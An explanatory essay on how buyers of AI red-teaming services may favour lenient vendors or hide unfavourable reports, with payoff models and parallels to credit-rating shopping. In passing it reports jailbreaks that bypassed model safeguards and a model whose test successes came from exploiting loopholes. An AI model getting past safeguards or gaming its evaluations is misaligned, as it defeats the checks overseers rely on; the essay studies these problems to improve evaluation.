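# Buyer demand for lenient AI red-team vendors and report shopping

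## Who pays for AI red teaming, and who relies on the report?

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour before other people do. A tester may try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, hide commands in a document that an AI agent will read, or try to get a customer-service assistant to reveal someone else's records. The US armed forces were using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and computer security later borrowed the idea (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024).

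AI companies do much of their red teaming themselves, but they also pay outside firms to do it. The outside firm is the vendor, and the company that chooses and pays it is the buyer. Often a third party, the reader, relies on the vendor's report without having commissioned it. The reader may be a customer, regulator, investor or insurer.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the buyer picks its own examiner. A buyer who gains from a good result may choose a vendor that is likely to find little, or may hire several vendors and show only the most favourable report. Both practices are called report shopping. The equivalent in financial auditing is opinion shopping, where a company looks for an auditor who will accept what its current one would not.

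### Buyers and vendors

The best-known buyers are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the tests in-house and brought in external evaluators for some of the rest. One was METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. OpenAI worked with Irregular, a specialist security firm, on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges in one of the firm's test suites, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

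Other buyers build products on somebody else's model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes two in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. One is an insurance provider whose AI agent rules on contested claims, and the other is a car company worried that its navigation assistant will distract drivers. No standard test covers either case.

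The largest group is probably ordinary enterprises that build little AI themselves but deploy tools such as customer chatbots, internal HR assistants and search over company documents. *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a February 2026 trade-press article from Help Net Security, puts most enterprise deployments in this simple category and adds that they still fail in familiar ways, such as leaking sensitive data.

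Vendors are just as varied. Besides Irregular, the specialists include Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and EquiStamp. Older security consultancies now offer AI red teaming too. One is the German firm usd, which remarks in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) that German-speaking customers would call most of this work penetration testing. Other vendors offer software that runs attacks automatically. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a directory from a non-profit software security foundation, has 39 entries under red teaming. They range from HiveTrace Red, a free open-source framework, to a console that gives small businesses ready-made attacks to paste into their own chatbots. Some companies in the directory, such as Vulcan, sell both red teaming and the protective filters a customer would need after a bad result.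 These companies have a commercial reason to find flaws, so financial incentives do not always favour leniency.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test frontier models, but they are public agencies and not vendors.

### The course of an engagement

Buyers have little information to help them choose a vendor. Fathom found that large companies seeking an evaluation call one of a few recognised vendors, because the field relies on reputation and personal networks.

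The buyer and vendor then agree on which system to test, which risks to test for, and what counts as a failure. Because there is no agreed standard, they usually have to write the criteria together, and Chowdhury reports doing so with every client. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows why these choices matter with the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks would help a team testing the doors but make a team trying to con the staff look suspicious. If the bank equips the team for the wrong threat, it may get a false sense of security.

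OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access the company gives outside testers. (OpenAI reserves "red teaming" for stress tests of safeguards and calls the wider programme third-party assessment, but the contractual questions are the same.) By default, testers get the version of the model meant for the public. When a test requires it, OpenAI also provides versions with fewer safeguards or lets testers read the model's written reasoning. The level of access can decide the result, since a tester with only the public version may get many refusals and learn little about what the model could do without safeguards.

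The buyer also sets the deadline. In July 2026, some testers of frontier models told Axios that they now sometimes get days where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap, and hit the cap before they can run thorough tests.

After the testing, the vendor sends draft findings and discusses them with the buyer. The buyer may accept that an attack works but deny that it matters. Buyers have a lot of room to do this because the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges. *Redeploying Fable 5* covers a public dispute that did not involve a hired vendor. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got the model to identify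 software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users. Anthropic then tested weaker models, found that they could do the same things, and classed the episode as routine defensive work that its filters happened to block. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique.

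The two parties disagreed about how serious the same finding was. One thought it justified a national-security order, and the other considered it borderline. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker could use them, and how easy they are to find. Until buyers and vendors share a scale like this, they settle severity by negotiation, and in a commissioned test the vendor is negotiating with the buyer who pays it.

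Finally, the buyer decides who sees the report. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the vendor's work product and the terms of the contract are OpenAI's confidential information, and a vendor needs written approval before it can publish research from the work. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has let several testers publish. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found no standard for disclosure. The organisers had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour that came up in only three of them.

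### What a clean report can mean

A clean report is one with no serious findings. It looks the same whether the system is sound or the search was weak.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Suppose there is an even chance, before any test, that a system has a serious flaw, and suppose that vendors never report a flaw that is not there. Take first a vendor who would find and report a real flaw nine times out of ten. A clean report from this vendor cuts the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 9%. With a vendor who would do so only twice in ten, the chance after a clean report is still about 44%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw beforehand and *d* is the vendor's chance of finding and reporting it, the chance that remains after a clean report is

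*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. A lenient vendor is one with a low *d*, either because it misses flaws or because it doesn't report them, and the reader does not know *d*.

*d* probably varies a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) collects some of the evidence. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times the computing budget on a set of simulated hacking exercises, their performance rose by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. This tested capability, not safeguards, but a safeguard test with a small budget can also miss what a larger one would find. The institute's experts also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They got the most out of it by building custom software that carried the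 attack from one turn of the conversation to the next. A vendor that tried only known jailbreak prompts might well have returned a clean report on the same safeguards.

Even a very long search supports only a narrow conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, government testers, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The Amazon bypass, which surfaced within days of the launch, was consistent with that finding because it was narrow, and Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist. But a reader who took "no universal jailbreak" to mean "no jailbreak" would not have expected it.

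Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the customer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term, and the usual examples are car repair and medicine. The seller is an expert who both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers who have paid the bill can still worry that the treatment was unnecessary or that the expert never provided it.

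Red teaming fits the definition only in part. A flaw that a vendor reports is easy to check, because the vendor can hand over the attack and the buyer can run it again. When a vendor reports no flaws, it is hard to check how thoroughly it searched. A later incident may expose a poor search, but a year without incidents may only mean that no capable attacker tried. The person harmed can also be different. The motorist in the textbook example wants a good repair and fears being cheated, whereas a buyer of red teaming may be content with a thin search. In that case, the report's readers are harmed, because they rely on a less thorough search than the report suggests.

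Buyers who do want a thorough search have trouble finding one. In February 2026 OWASP released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a guide intended to help them tell meaningful adversarial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security's summary, the warning signs include stock jailbreak collections passed off as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that look only at a model's text when the model can also take actions. Good signs include reproducible attacks that span several turns, new findings, and human checks on anything severe.

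The existence of a guide is modest evidence that buyers are confused, and nobody seems to have counted how many are. But people on different sides of the market agree that there is confusion. Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown sells assurance services and would gain from a system that certified the good firms. The UK government has less of a stake, and its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls the quality of what the country's AI assurance market sells "currently unclear". That market, which covers much more than red teaming, has over 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024.

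OWASP's guide lists warning signs to help buyers avoid weak vendors. A buyer who wanted a weak vendor could use the same list to find one.

### Learning what to fix, and persuading a reader

Why would anyone want that? It depends on what the report is for.

A buyer can use a report to learn what to fix. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls one version of this "supplementation". Outside experts provide skills or capacity that the developer's own staff lack, and the results are for internal use. A lenient vendor is useless for this purpose, because the buyer pays for the test and still doesn't know about the flaws the vendor missed, which remain unfixed.

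A buyer can also use a report to persuade others. The companies that Fathom interviewed want independent assurance that they can point to, and the likely audience is a regulator, an insurer or a large customer. If that audience believes a clean report, the report is valuable to the buyer even if the system is unsound. The demand for leniency comes from this second use, and its strength depends on how much the buyer itself would lose from an undetected flaw.

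One report often serves both purposes, and the two conflict. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This seems right. An engineer who expects the findings to stay inside the company will point the testers to the parts of the system that seem weak, but has a reason to keep quiet about them if the findings are going to a customer.

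Hiring more than one vendor is not suspect in itself. Testers differ in skill and method, and the Frontier Model Forum reasonably argues that confidence should rise when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. Chowdhury sees clients "stacking" evaluations, running a series of tests on a product because no single one is enough. Reopening an unwelcome result can also be legitimate, because first results can be mistaken. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it initially estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The correction was honest, even though it made the model look less capable and so less worrying, and OpenAI cites both figures and the reason for the change.

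A buyer seeking an honest second opinion picks the second vendor for its competence and shows the reader both reports, including the worse one. A buyer who is report shopping picks a vendor that will probably give the answer the buyer wants, or waits for the results and withholds the bad ones. The two can be very hard to tell apart from outside, because a reader who holds one clean report does not know how many others exist. Under terms like those OpenAI published, a vendor whose report was withheld would need the buyer's written permission to disclose its contents.

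## When does a buyer gain from a vendor that finds little?

A buyer gains from a lenient vendor when a reported flaw would cost the buyer more than an unreported one. A small model using only invented numbers illustrates when this happens.

Suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability *p*. If the flaw is there, a strict vendor finds and reports it with probability *d_S*, and a lenient vendor does so with a lower probability, *d_L*. A reported flaw costs the buyer *F*, the finding cost, which covers repairs, delay and lost sales. An unreported flaw stays in the system and causes damage of size *L* with probability *h*. The buyer bears only a share *s* of that damage, through lawsuits, refunds and lost reputation, and other people bear the rest. The buyer's borne harm, *B* = *s·h·L*, is the average cost to the buyer of an unreported flaw.

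With the strict vendor, the buyer's expected cost is *p*[*d_S·F* + (1 − *d_S*)*B*]. The lenient vendor's formula is the same with *d_L* in place of *d_S*. If both vendors charge the same fee and readers trust both reports equally, the buyer's gain from choosing the strict vendor is the difference between the two:

*p*(*d_S* − *d_L*)(*B* − *F*).

Only the last bracket can be negative, so the buyer prefers the lenient vendor exactly when *F* exceeds *B*. The chance of a flaw and the gap between the vendors affect how much money is at stake, but not which vendor the buyer prefers.

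Let *p* = 0.5, *d_S* = 0.8, *d_L* = 0.3, *F* = $2 million, *h* = 0.1 and *L* = $50 million. An unreported flaw then does $5 million of damage on average. The table compares a buyer who bears a fifth of that damage with one who bears three fifths.

| | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Borne harm *B* | $1m | $3m |
| Buyer's expected cost, strict vendor | $0.90m | $1.10m |
| Buyer's expected cost, lenient vendor | $0.65m | $1.35m |
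| Better for the buyer | lenient, by $0.25m | strict, by $0.25m |
| Better for society | strict, by $0.75m | strict, by $0.75m |

The buyer's preference switches at *s* = 0.4, where *B* equals *F*. Society prefers the strict vendor throughout, because it bears the whole $5 million whoever pays. When the buyer's share is a fifth, choosing the lenient vendor saves the buyer $0.25 million and costs everyone else $1 million. (The society row counts all of *F* as a real loss. If some of the lost sales simply go to a competitor, strictness is worth more than $0.75 million.)

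That buyer would do even better without a test, since its expected cost would then be $0.5 million. It commissions a test only because some reader wants to see a report.

The model also rests on the strong assumption that a reported flaw costs *F* whether or not the buyer wants to fix it. A buyer who learned of a flaw in private could leave it alone if repair cost more than the harm the buyer would bear, so a strict vendor would never be worse for that buyer than a lenient one. Buyers therefore have a reason to prefer leniency only if findings are hard to ignore, either because a reader will see the report or because the report itself makes it more expensive to do nothing.

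### Readers who pay more for a strict report

Readers may not trust both reports equally. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies sellers who choose their own certifier. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt the product or pay more for it.

To add this to the model, let *R* be the extra amount that readers pay for a clean report from the strict vendor. The strict vendor returns a clean report with probability 1 − *p·d_S*, so the buyer's gain from choosing it becomes

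*p*(*d_S* − *d_L*)(*B* − *F*) + (1 − *p·d_S*)*R*.

For the buyer who bears a fifth of the damage, the first term is −$0.25 million and the chance of a clean report is 0.6, so the strict vendor is the better choice when *R* exceeds about $0.42 million.

After a clean report, the chance that a flaw remains is about 17% with the strict vendor and 41% with the lenient one. A reader who bore all of the $4 million in average damage that does not fall on the buyer would pay up to $0.98 million more for the strict report, which is more than enough to change the buyer's choice. But a corporate customer may bear little of the harm that a chatbot does to strangers, and the premium is too small if readers together bear less than about two fifths of the outside damage.

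Readers also have to know which vendor is strict. Rehse, Valet and Walter point out in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024) that results are hard to compare without a standard method. If readers cannot tell the vendors apart, *R* is zero and the choice again depends on *F* and *B*.

A premium also affects some buyers more than others. Suppose *s* stays at 0.2 and buyers have a private view of how sound their systems are. A confident buyer, with *p* = 0.1, needs a premium of only about $54,000 to prefer the strict vendor, while a worried buyer, with *p* = 0.9, needs about $1.6 million. At any premium in between, the confident buyer chooses the strict vendor and the worried buyer chooses the lenient one.

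Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, model a certifier with no competitors and find that it earns most when its reputation for accuracy is middling. Good sellers want an accurate certifier. Bad sellers fear exposure, but they also want a certificate that good sellers hold, because otherwise it is worthless. The certifier collects its fee in advance and gets nothing extra for a favourable verdict, but the wish to attract future customers can be enough to make it less accurate.

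Lerner and Tirole find that the more attractive an offering already is to users, the friendlier the certifier its owner chooses, because the owner needs less added credibility. If that carries over to AI, the developers of the most popular models may be under the least market pressure to hire strict vendors. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole also find conditions under which sellers first apply to a demanding certifier that is not transparent, then try a less demanding one if it rejects them.

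### Managers and launch dates

The model assumes a single buyer, but a company's managers have their own finding costs and borne harms. The company that bears 60% of the damage is better off with the strict vendor. Suppose, though, that the manager who picks the vendor has a bonus tied to the launch date and expects to change jobs before half of any damage comes to light. That manager weighs a $2 million finding cost against only $1.5 million of borne harm, and picks the lenient vendor against the company's interest.

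*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same tension at the level of the firm. Frontier developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also judging when their own systems are too risky to release. Florida alleges an example in its June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state claims that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and evaluated the model for one week when it needed months. The state also claims that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. These allegations concern the time allowed for testing, not the choice of an outside vendor.

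### A written record of known flaws

A finding can also hurt a company later, because it shows that the company knew about the problem. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and knowingly releasing a dangerous product (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Attorneys general in other states are demanding internal documents on subjects including the safety of minors (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*).

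In the model, a written finding raises the buyer's share of the damage from a known flaw it leaves unrepaired. For the earlier buyer with *s* = 0.2, an unknown flaw costs $1 million, assuming no outsider sees the report unless there is a lawsuit. If the finding would raise the buyer's share to 0.5, leaving the flaw in place would cost $2.5 million, so the buyer would pay $2 million to repair it. If the share would rise only to 0.3, leaving the flaw would cost $1.5 million, and the buyer would not repair it. Either way, the buyer would rather not have found the flaw. In the second case, the fear of liability discourages a thorough search without leading to a repair.

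Lawyers have raised this concern about AI red teaming. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, write that good red teaming leaves a considerable paper trail, and that companies have a "countervailing disincentive" to create one. They recommend using attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold communications made for legal advice from an opponent in a lawsuit. They advise having outside counsel hire the vendor, and using a different vendor for ordinary business testing. When they wrote, no court had ruled on whether privilege covers red teaming. Even if it does, it doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a company that shows outsiders a summary risks losing protection for the rest. Privilege may therefore help a buyer who wants to learn what to fix, but it is poorly suited to a report meant to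 persuade a reader.

The best evidence on how companies behave comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report after a breach. One investigator said that under 5% of cases have a formal report, because a report "would have to document all the screw ups".

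Red teaming is closer to the penetration tests and risk assessments that companies commission before any breach, and the interviews were more mixed on these. Several lawyers saw it as part of their job to prevent assessments that made the client's security look bad. One cut "dramatic language" before the client saw the document, and another told the security firm to leave a terrible assessment as a draft. A third said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. The lawyers defended this by saying that security firms exaggerate to sell more work.

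Most of the people interviewed doubted that fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing. They called the danger "more theoretical rather than real", because the benefits of better security far outweigh the legal risk. This is good evidence against companies avoiding testing altogether, but weaker evidence against a demand for leniency, since a company can want the test and still want a mild report. A mild report may even be safer than none, since one lawyer thought a judge would see a missing breach report as a transparent effort to hide information from plaintiffs.

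A December 2025 ruling may make shallow tests more attractive to buyers. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, described in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026), a court held that a party using its own AI investigation as evidence must also hand over the unsuccessful attempts. The ruling concerned tests run for a lawsuit. If courts applied it to red teaming, a developer that relied on a clean report in its defence would have to disclose the work behind it, and it would have little to disclose if the vendor had done little testing.

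### Honest ignorance

A buyer can also end up with a lenient vendor without wanting one. In the model, the buyer that bears 60% of the damage should be willing to pay up to $0.25 million more for the strict vendor. But if it can't tell which vendor is strict, it has no reason to pay more and may take the cheaper or faster offer.

Vendors can also be lenient by accident, because of a small budget or a weak set-up. OpenAI warns of the opposite error, in which a test with too large a budget makes a problem seem more likely or severe than it is. The model above leaves out false alarms, but they matter to real buyers, and a buyer who drops a vendor for raising too many may be acting in good faith.

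### Would competing evaluators race to the bottom?

Users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, discussed these incentives when the market was very small. The post *Would more model evals teams be good?* asks what would happen if several groups like ARC Evals (now METR) competed for business from large technology companies.

The author describes two scenarios. In one, a government requires a certificate from an approved evaluator before a company may train a model past a certain point or deploy it in certain ways, and the more lenient evaluators win market share. In the other, companies want something like penetration testing because public failures would hurt their share price or because they take catastrophic risks seriously, so evaluators compete to find the most bugs. The author worries that this could also go wrong, because the bugs that are easiest to find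 may have little to do with rare and catastrophic behaviour.

In the payoff model, the scenarios differ because *F* and *B* differ. Where a certificate is compulsory, a bad finding blocks the product, so *F* is very large, but *B* is no larger than before. Where companies fear public failures, *B* is large and they want strict vendors. The worry about easy bugs is separate. A vendor can have a high *d* for common flaws and a low *d* for the rare flaw that matters most, and a buyer who counts findings will not notice.

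People who replied disagreed about how likely a race was. One found it plausible but had the impression that others were confident it wouldn't happen, perhaps because the labs cared about the risks and few groups were doing the work. The same reply quoted *How evals might or might not prevent catastrophic risks*, which gives a roughly 10% chance that much less demanding standards would crowd out strict ones, though it calls its numbers wild guesses. In its scenario, the labs act in good faith. They trust a consulting firm with experience in other industries and then feel that they have dealt with the problem.

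Another reply argued that having a single evaluator was neither achievable nor desirable, and that incentives should be designed to make competition helpful. A third proposed testing whether evaluators catch deliberately flawed models mixed in with the real ones. It also suggested that evaluators pay the developer a large sum when they miss something, but acknowledged that this would be useless if a catastrophe left nobody alive to collect the money.

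In Bouvard and Levy's model, the effect of competition depends on how many certificates a seller can hold. If each seller can use only one certifier, good sellers choose the most reputable one, and competition pushes certifiers to be more accurate. If sellers can cheaply get certificates from two, they do, and each certifier has a reason to be less accurate than it would be alone. AI developers often use several testers, which matches the second, less favorable case. Even with one certifier per seller, the benefit of competition depends on the market learning each product's true quality soon after certification, so that inaccurate certifiers are exposed. This could take years if the flaw in an AI system is rare.

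Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that companies may "opinion-shop" for lax evaluations and set off a race to the bottom if regulation is inadequate. They present this as a risk and do not document a case of a developer opinion-shopping.

A later LessWrong post, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, argues instead that evaluators depend on developers for access to models. Its author, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, reports hearing from insiders that evaluators would lose this access if they publicly criticised the companies. Several commenters thought the post overstated its case, and one replied that having evaluators already in place makes it easier for lawmakers to require their use. But if the author is right about access, even an evaluator with no competitors would have a reason to go easy on a developer.

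## How can shopping bias reports when every tester is honest?

A buyer can mislead readers by hiring several honest vendors and choosing which report to show.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, half have a serious flaw. Any vendor that tests a flawed system has an 80% chance of finding the flaw, whatever the other vendors find. Vendors report everything they find and never raise a false alarm.

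### The best of several tests

With one test per system, the vendors catch 400 of the 500 flawed systems and pass the other 100, along with all 500 sound systems. So a system with a clean report has a 16.7% chance of being flawed (100 of 600), the same as with the strict vendor earlier.

Now suppose each buyer can hire up to three vendors and shows the reader one clean report if it gets any. All three vendors find the flaw in a flawed system with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so 244 of the 500 flawed systems get at least one clean report. The reader now sees 744 clean reports, 244 of them for flawed systems, so a system with a clean report has a 32.8% chance of being flawed.

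With five vendors, all of them find the flaw with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328. About 336 flawed systems get through, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 336/836, or 40.2%. For *n* tests the formula is

(1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (2 − 0.8ⁿ),

which creeps up towards 50% as *n* grows. That was the chance of a flaw before anyone tested anything, so a clean report from a buyer with unlimited attempts is worthless.

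Suppose a buyer instead runs three tests and shows three clean reports. All three vendors miss a flaw with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so only 4 of the 500 flawed systems get three clean reports, and the chance of a flaw is 4/504, or 0.8%. The vendors and tests are the same in both cases, so the chance rises from 0.8% to 32.8% because the buyer is free to leave reports out.

Showing more than one report does not remove the bias either. If a buyer runs five tests and shows two clean reports, the chance of a flaw is 20.8%, which is higher than after a single clean report from a buyer who ran only one test. A reader who assumed the buyer had run only the two tests shown would put the chance at 3.8%.

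Shopping is also cheap for buyers with sound systems, because their systems pass the first test and they can stop. A buyer with a flawed system who stops at the first clean report or after three tests, whichever comes first, pays for 2.44 tests on average.

Checking the vendor's credentials doesn't help the reader here, because its record would correctly show that it catches 80% of flaws. With five attempts, the buyer's chance of being caught still falls to 33%, about the same as with the lenient vendor described earlier, which found only 30% of flaws.

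Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by asking the public to vote between two anonymous answers. It let some companies enter several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To measure the effect of luck alone, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052. The gap was well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart with nine models between them.

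Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe the model is, and the companies were choosing among versions of a product rather than testers. But the same statistics apply to choosing among testers. The voters had no stake in the result, and the best of several noisy scores was still too high on average.

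### Flaws that every vendor misses

All these figures assume that vendors miss different flaws. Suppose instead that every vendor misses the same fifth of flaws and catches the rest. Each vendor still finds 80% of flaws, but they always agree. The table also includes a halfway case, in which one flaw in ten is invisible to every vendor and each independently finds eight-ninths of the rest.

| Chance of a flaw after the reader sees... | Separate misses | Half shared | Fully shared |
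|---|---|---|---|
| one clean report, from one test | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| one clean report, from up to three tests | 32.8% | 26.9% | 16.7% |
| one clean report, from up to five tests | 40.2% | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| three clean reports, from three tests | 0.8% | 9.2% | 16.7% |

When vendors miss the same flaws, shopping is less useful to the buyer, because a second vendor will not overlook what the first one found. Repeating the tests honestly also loses most of its value. In the halfway case, a reader who treats three clean reports as independent will think the system is more than ten times safer than it is.

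It isn't clear where AI red teaming falls in this table. The buyer sets the access, budget and deadline, and vendors given the same public version of the model for the same short period will tend to miss the same things. But *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that assessors use different threat models and scoring rubrics, and that red-teaming results depend on the tester's skill. Fathom adds that an AI system may answer an identical prompt differently after an update, after a change of settings, or by chance, so the same vendor may get a different result when it repeats a test.

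The right remedy also depends on the cause of the bias. After the 2008 financial crisis, one explanation for the inflated ratings of mortgage securities was that the rating agencies had all made the same honest mistake, such as underestimating how many borrowers would default together. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, compare this with two other explanations, that agencies inflated ratings to please the clients who paid them and that clients shopped for ratings. Forcing buyers to show every report would fix the bias from shopping but would not correct a mistake that every report shares.

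### Readers who take a report at face value

Skreta and Veldkamp's own explanation is shopping, and their model of it is in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). An issuer wants to sell an asset whose value investors do not know. Two rating agencies can each estimate the value, and their estimates are noisy but unbiased. The issuer pays for a private "shadow" rating, decides whether to get another, and then decides which to publish. Publishing costs a further fee. Finally, investors bid for the asset, and its price is

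(1/*r*) × [expected value − *ρ* × variance × *x*],

where *r* is the return on a safe investment, *ρ* is how much investors dislike risk, and *x* is the amount for sale.

The formula shows why an issuer might publish a rating lower than its best one. An extra rating gives investors more information, which reduces the variance and raises the price. But a low rating also reduces the expected value. If the two ratings are close, the gain from lower variance can exceed the loss from lower expected value, and the issuer publishes both. It hides the lower one if they are far apart.

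How far apart the ratings are depends on how noisy they are, which Skreta and Veldkamp call complexity. If ratings are normally distributed around the true value, the higher of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the highest of five is 1.16 too high. So noisier ratings make the published rating more biased, even though no individual rating is biased.

In their introduction, Skreta and Veldkamp describe a threshold of asset complexity above which issuers gain by shopping for ratings and ratings inflation appears. For simpler assets, the agencies nearly agree and issuers publish every rating. This helps them explain why inflation became a concern only when complicated mortgage products took off, even though issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s.

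The detailed results are messier. For very simple assets, a second rating adds so little that publishing it isn't worth the fee. In the worked example, an issuer with two typical ratings publishes one when complexity is low, both when it is moderate, and one again when it is high. If ratings become noisy enough, issuers stop buying them and the bias disappears. The threshold is best read as a claim about the middle of the range, where ratings are noisy enough to differ but still good enough for investors to care.

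In this model, adding agencies increases the bias or, at best, leaves it unchanged. An issuer that publishes only its highest rating gains from having more ratings to choose from, as in the earlier step from three vendors to five. Competition may also lower the price of a rating and so encourage issuers to buy more. This bias would remain even if no vendor softened its findings to win business.

In the model, an issuer who plans to shop may also prefer to design a more complex asset, because the ratings will then be more spread out. A red-team buyer could do the equivalent by leaving the test criteria vague. Each vendor would then decide for itself what counts as a serious flaw, so the buyer would have a wider choice of results than if the vendors all applied the same precise test and mostly agreed.

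All this depends on Skreta and Veldkamp's assumption that investors take each published rating at face value and never ask whether the issuer has hidden another. They justify it by arguing that investors had learned from decades of simple assets, whose ratings were reliable, and needed time to notice the change. They expect that issuers would have to publish every rating if investors understood exactly what issuers were doing. In their shorter article, they suggest that if investors now mentally discount ratings, the problem "has corrected itself".

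### Readers who expect shopping

That last suggestion is too optimistic if the model in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) is right. Investors in the model are fully rational and know that issuers shop. Shopping can still survive, depending on whether investors can see which agencies an issuer has used.

Suppose a reader in the red-teaming example knows that the buyer hired three vendors, but the buyer shows only one report, which is clean. If the other two were also clean, the buyer would have shown them to cut the reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 16.7% to 0.8%. So at least one of the missing reports must contain a finding. Since vendors raise no false alarms, the reader can conclude that the system is flawed, and hiding the report doesn't help the buyer.

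The same reasoning works when results come in grades. Every seller with the top grade publishes it. Readers then know that a seller who doesn't publish has a lower grade, so sellers with the next grade publish too, to avoid being mistaken for those below them. This continues down the scale until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling, an idea that goes back to work by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom in 1980 and 1981.

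In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, an issuer does not know whether its project is good or bad. Two agencies can each give it a high or a low rating, and each is right more often than not. The average project would lose money, so the issuer can sell its project only with a high rating. The model also assumes that one rating is worth its cost to society but a second is not. When investors can see which ratings the issuer has bought, the issuer does not shop and investors are not misled. The issuer buys one rating, publishes it if it is high, and drops the project if it is low.

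This good outcome may not hold when purchases are secret. An issuer that already has one high rating can buy another. If the second is also high, the issuer publishes both and gets a better price. If it is low, the issuer hides it and sells at the price it would have got anyway. The issuer then loses only the fee, so it will shop unless the fee is high enough. Sangiorgi and Spatt also describe a pattern closer to what most people mean by shopping, in which an issuer with a low first rating tries the other agency and, if the second rating is high, publishes only that one.

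Investors anticipate this and pay less for an asset with a single high rating. Where issuers with one high rating sometimes buy a second, the price is

*E*(H) − *q* × [*E*(H) − *E*(H, L)].

*E*(H) is the asset's value if the high rating is the only one, *E*(H, L) is its value given one high and one low rating, and *q* is the probability that the issuer is hiding a low rating.

This doesn't unravel because an issuer that bought only one rating has no way to prove it. Investors can't treat a missing second rating as proof of bad news, since it may never have existed.

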